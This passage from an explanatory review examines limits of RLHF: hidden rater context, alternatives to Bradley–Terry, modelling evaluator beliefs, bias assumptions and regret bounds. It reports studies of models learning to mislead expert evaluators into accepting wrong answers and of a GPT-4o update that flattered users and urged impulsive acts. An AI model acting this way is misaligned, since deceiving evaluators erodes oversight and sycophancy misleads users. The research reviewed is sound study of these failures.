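Their alternative gives each output a distribution of possible scores. It adds assumptions about the distribution's form and treats the scores of two compared outputs as independent, although the same rater judges both. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model reduced this to 13.4% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without that cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model. The improvement therefore came from choosing to be cautious when raters disagree, a choice the ratings alone can't justify.

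Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example of the evaluator who overlooks B's value, a wide distribution could alert a developer that something is odd about B, but it couldn't show whether the zeros are mistakes.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model's scores always put outputs in a consistent order, so the model can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each output's single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each output i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log odds of preferring i to j are aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. If every b is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values allow cycles, and with enough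 numbers per output the model can reproduce any pattern of log odds. On a test of cyclic preferences, it was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

Without a score to maximise, developers need a new goal for training, such as a policy whose answers raters would prefer to those of any rival policy. This would fix the error in Xing's example of uneven attention, in which the Bradley–Terry model ranked B above A although 60% of raters preferred A. The new model could match the votes exactly, and A would win because it beats both alternatives. But the model would reproduce a shared liking for a familiar format just as accurately. It also compares single outputs, so it doesn't capture preferences about a whole collection, such as gender balance across stories. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of RLHF, but Casper et al.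 could reply that it is no longer RLHF.

In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only hovering in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating an evaluator's approval as feedback on the behaviour they believed they saw. This replaces the assumption that evaluators perceive outputs correctly with two others: that an output's value is a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer knows which features the evaluator believes are present.

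Suppose an evaluator cares about whether an answer is correct and whether it is confident. They rate a confident wrong answer 5 because they believe it is correct, which shows only that the two features are worth 5 together. If they rate another answer 1 because they believe it is confident but wrong, confidence must be worth 1 and correctness 4. The developer can now work out that the first answer deserves 1, although the evaluator never noticed the mistake. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the values of all possible behaviours if the evaluator's beliefs about what they are shown are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. If the evaluator always believes that confident answers are correct, the ambiguity remains.

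The main difficulty is knowing what the human evaluators believe. Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of these beliefs is unrealistic and show that a less exact one is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of large pre-trained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they call the suggestion preliminary.

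In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward function from several types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the system. They must model separately how people produce each type, and assume that the same reward underlies them all.

They tested what happens when one of these models is wrong. For example, they simulated raters who chose almost at random while the algorithm assumed they were highly reliable. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted like this, the combined method kept at least 90% of its normal performance in two gridworlds, but methods that used one type of feedback sometimes kept as little as 10%. When demonstrations were corrupted, the combined method kept only 38% to 50%.

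These results show that good feedback can compensate for noisy feedback. Baur and colleagues used only simulated feedback, and they mostly tested wrong noise levels rather than a bias shared by every type of feedback. For example, people who find a confident error convincing may rate it highly, prefer it in comparisons and see no reason to stop the system.

### Using the assumptions that people share

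Like the Bradley–Terry model, these repairs avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by making assumptions. Optimists can accept this. People often infer each other's preferences correctly, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. If a student starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline, friends conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that the student enjoys missing deadlines. Developers could build such assumptions into AI systems. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for supplementing observation with simple normative assumptions.

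Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much one such assumption helps. They simulated twelve demonstrators with different biases in gridworlds and trained a neural network to learn how each one planned. In one version, they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner, which built in the assumption that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. In another, they first trained it on tasks where they knew the demonstrator's reward. A third version had neither advantage. They measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, and how often each method predicted the moves of a rational demonstrator in new gridworlds.

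| Model of the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward, average of all twelve | Correct predictions, rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with neither advantage | 2.6% | 72.4% |

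The last row shows the theorem in practice. The network with no assumption about competence predicted behaviour best, but the rewards inferred with it were almost worthless. A modest assumption raised the result from 2.6% to 86.4%.

Learning biases from data still had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. With a rational demonstrator, a model that planned exactly achieved 98.1%, about ten percentage points more than the learned models. Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended combining data with existing knowledge of human psychology. Their averages are more favorable to learning, since the exact model failed badly with some of the noisier demonstrators and averaged only 71.9%.

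Assuming competence worked here because most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal. It would not help with evaluators who are reliably fooled by confident answers. A developer would need a different assumption for those evaluators, such as the one that favours slow judgements over quick ones.

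## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

### Can developers supply the missing assumptions, and check them?

The pessimists' theorem and the optimists' theorem are compatible. In the earlier example of the longer answer, the votes determine only that θ + b = 1.2, where θ is the true difference in reward and b is the raters' liking for length. A developer who knows nothing about b can't rule out θ = −1 with b = 2.2, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Hong and colleagues' theorem covers a developer who knows b to within 0.2, and therefore also knows θ to within 0.2. The two sides disagree about where knowledge of b could come from.

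Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tried to calculate what such knowledge is worth. A learner has to decide between two known reward functions, which differ only on a fraction α of contexts. On those contexts, feedback has a bias of size ε. Contexts arrive at random, and the learner may request a comparison on each. Let γ be the average reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. After n contexts, the expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least:

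(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε)

Gaikwad then adds a "calibration oracle", a source that flags the contexts with biased feedback but doesn't correct it. The learner takes a majority vote on the flagged contexts, which reduces the loss to a target η after an expected number of contexts of at most:

[1/(2αε²)] × ln(γ/η)

Gaikwad concludes that the oracle overcomes the barrier, but the two bounds don't show this. Suppose α is 1%, ε is 0.1 and the target is a hundredth of γ. Under the first bound, a learner needs at least 3,970 contexts, while the procedure with the oracle uses about 23,000. The proof of the first bound also covers a learner who already knows which contexts are biased, so it can't show that this knowledge helps. The oracle could still save labels, since only about 230 of the 23,000 contexts would need a label.

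The definition of bias causes a more serious problem. Under one reward function, raters pick the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε, and under the other with probability ½ − ε. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, ε is 0.1, and A is better under the first function while B is better under the second. In the first case, raters choose A 60% of the time. In the second, they choose B 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's pair of opposites, the labels look the same in both cases, so no majority vote can tell the two cases apart.

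The procedure works if raters tend to prefer the better answer in both cases, but then their feedback is only noisy. When raters are misled, the oracle would have to reveal the direction of their error as well as its location. Gaikwad's third theorem, on imperfect oracles, relies on an inequality that fails when the oracle never raises a false alarm. The article is a working paper that describes simulations but does not report results.

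Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make an explicit assumption to settle which answers count as better. In their model, a rater's log odds of choosing answer a¹ over a⁰ are σ(x) × [r(a¹) − r(a⁰)], where r is the reward and σ(x) is the reliability of a rater with background x. A negative σ means that the rater tends to choose the worse answer. Reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward leaves the log odds unchanged, so comparisons alone can't rule out the reversal. Liu and colleagues rule it out by making σ(x) the sum of a known term and a learned one. For example, a developer might set the reliability of specialists to 1 and learn how far other raters differ from them. The data could then show that other raters are less reliable than the specialists, but not that the specialists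 tend to choose the worse answer, because the model assumes they don't.

Developers can test such an assumption where they know the right answers, as Xing could with the tilted bars. Gaikwad suggests estimating the bias from comparisons that adjudicators have settled, which assumes that the adjudicators are right. Neither method works directly on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. The most useful evidence would show whether a correction fitted on easy questions still works on hard ones whose answers become known later.

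### How much harm does the remaining error do?

Some rating errors do no harm because they cancel out. If a rater scores every answer to medical questions two points too low, the error disappears when a developer compares the scores of two answers to the same question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning from differences between ratings removes errors that depend only on the prompt, although the estimates can become noisier. A rater's preference for longer answers doesn't cancel, because it depends on the answer as well.

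Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculated what persistent errors cost a system that keeps learning from them. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the system's output with a reference output. Each source's probability of preferring the system's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but over all rounds these differences add up to at most ω. Regret here is the total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the system's output. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least:

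max(√(K/M), ω)

The first term comes from random noise and shrinks as the developer adds sources, but the second term doesn't shrink. To prove this, Shi and colleagues imagine two options. The ideal judge slightly prefers one of them to the reference, but all the sources answer at random. The system can't learn which option is better, so on average it chooses wrongly half the time. With 10,000 rounds and a preference of 5 percentage points, ω is 500 and the average regret is 250, regardless of the number of sources.

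Both sides can use this result. If the average error per round stays constant, the loss continues for as long as the system runs. But Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret, in the simplest setting, is at most of the order of √(K/M) + ω, so halving the error halves its contribution to the bound. A standard algorithm that treats the labels as correct can do much worse, and in their counterexample its regret grows like ω√K. If K is 10,000 and ω is 50, that is 5,000, compared with 50 for the error term in the first bound, before constants.

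The improved algorithm needs an upper limit on ω, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true error is larger. This limit can't be determined from the labels. It must also hold for whatever outputs the system later produces, so an error rate measured on ordinary outputs could be far too low if training steers the system towards outputs that raters misjudge.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose answers they could check automatically. They had experts judge outputs from before and after training, and found that RLHF had made the experts more likely to accept wrong answers as right. A human-feedback model fitted to the earlier outputs would have underestimated the experts' later mistakes. Refitting it might have helped, but in these domains a developer could have trained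 on the automatic checks instead. The experts' added mistakes were mainly due to weak oversight, and the models tested are now old.

The best-known failure of a deployed system had several causes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

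The GPT-4o episode is better evidence of poor oversight than of a limit on modelling. A better model of human feedback might have helped, because a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was useful or merely pleasant. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers had told it that the model felt slightly off. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because its other tests looked good and trial users liked it. Since the main reward signal had previously restrained the behaviour, weighting the signals differently might have been enough to prevent the problem.

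Raters don't favour flattery equally everywhere, either. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three human preference datasets. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
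|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Some of this agreement is appropriate, since users are often right. The variation suggests that collecting data differently could prevent some sycophancy without a new model of the rater. It doesn't show which change would work, because the datasets differ in raters, prompts and instructions.

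Even a small bias in the data can matter if training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers, and traces this pattern to a particular bias in the labels. In its experiments, the resulting bias in the reward predicted which way behaviour changed.

Some sycophancy arises before RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive training stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any post-training. The base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, but every later version gave way more often, including those trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. A better reward model might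 have reduced either behaviour later, but it couldn't have stopped them from arising, unless the example answers came from models trained on feedback.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a standard model of human feedback and once with a repaired one, on tasks where researchers know the right answers but raters often don't. If the repaired feedback model still gave better results as optimisation increased, that would be strong evidence for the optimists.

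### Does a repaired method still count as RLHF?

Whether a limit is fundamental in Casper et al.'s sense depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper et al. count a method as RLHF only if it includes all three steps described earlier, including training a reward model to imitate people's evaluations.

| Method | Do people judge the outputs? | Is there a learned reward model? | Is it RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
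| Comparisons plus response times | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless "imitate" is strict |
| AI feedback guided by written principles | No, an AI system does | Usually | No |
| Automatically checkable rewards | No | No | No |
| Direct preference optimisation | Yes | No separate one | No |

In the first case, the reward model uses response times to find differences that raters missed, so it corrects their evaluations. If "imitate" is read strictly, every such correction would take a method outside RLHF, and the limit would be true by definition. Casper and colleagues evidently don't intend this, because they recommend correcting for human biases as a way to address RLHF's problems.

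In the second case, people write the principles and an AI system applies them. Casper and colleagues point out that this feedback still depends on humans, who produce the AI system's training data and control its prompts. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

Automatic checks remove the human rater, but whoever writes a test for a program still assumes that passing it means the program does what its users need. If the test omits an important case, the reward is wrong even though no model of human feedback was involved.

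Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning, so it does not meet the definition of RLHF. But its standard form relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so a developer who switches to it from RLHF can still have the same misspecification.

OpenAI says it trained its 2025 models first on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. These signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written specification and popular with users. A check for correctness may need no model of a rater, but people still choose the signals and how much each one counts. That choice can also go wrong, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

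Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested grading rubrics, another place where human assumptions can end up. They used a language model to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into rubrics, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against the grades. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Although no human rated the answers, a mistaken idea of what supporting someone involves could still affect the result.

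No experiment can settle which methods count as RLHF. The more practical question is whether the assumptions about people behind each reward signal are correct, and developers can answer it by writing those assumptions down and testing them separately.

### Is disagreement between people a modelling error?

When two raters disagree, one of them may be mistaken, or they may want different things. Liu and colleagues' model of rater reliability allows only for the first possibility, because it assumes that all raters share one reward function. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer gentle answers, 30% prefer blunt ones, and their backgrounds predict which group they belong to. The model can fit their votes by giving the minority a negative reliability, which treats a difference in taste as bad judgement. Shi and colleagues also measure every source against one ideal judge, and leave the case of people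 with different goals to future work.

A richer model can describe the disagreement correctly by giving each group its own reward function, but it doesn't determine which answer to give when everyone must receive the same one. Choosing the answer with the highest total value would favour the blunt one only if the minority who prefer it cared more than 7/3 times as strongly as the majority. Comparisons made by different people can't establish this because they don't measure strength of preference on a common scale. A developer could instead follow the majority or protect whichever group would lose most, but the comparisons don't justify either rule.

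Gaikwad gives a lower bound on the loss that conflicting objectives cause. Suppose three objectives each favour a different answer in a fraction α of contexts, and each objective's loss is at least m when its favoured answer isn't chosen. Gaikwad's bound is that the three losses add up to at least αm. The proof supports 2αm, because whichever answer is chosen, at least two of the three objectives favour a different one. If α is 30% and m is 1 point, the combined loss averages at least 0.6 points per context. This loss remains even if the developer knows everyone's preferences perfectly.

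Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers, but this can make models more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Personalizing answers also doesn't resolve conflicts over requests that affect others, such as help with a misleading advertisement.

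Casper and colleagues recommend studying RLHF through social choice theory, which analyses how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Optimists can agree with this and still object to calling conflict between people's preferences a limit of RLHF, since Casper and colleagues describe it as a problem for alignment in general.

Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement among raters is due to error by giving them the same facts and more time, then measuring how much disagreement remains. If people still disagree after careful thought, someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much. Collecting more feedback doesn't settle this, because whoever collects it must first choose whom to ask.
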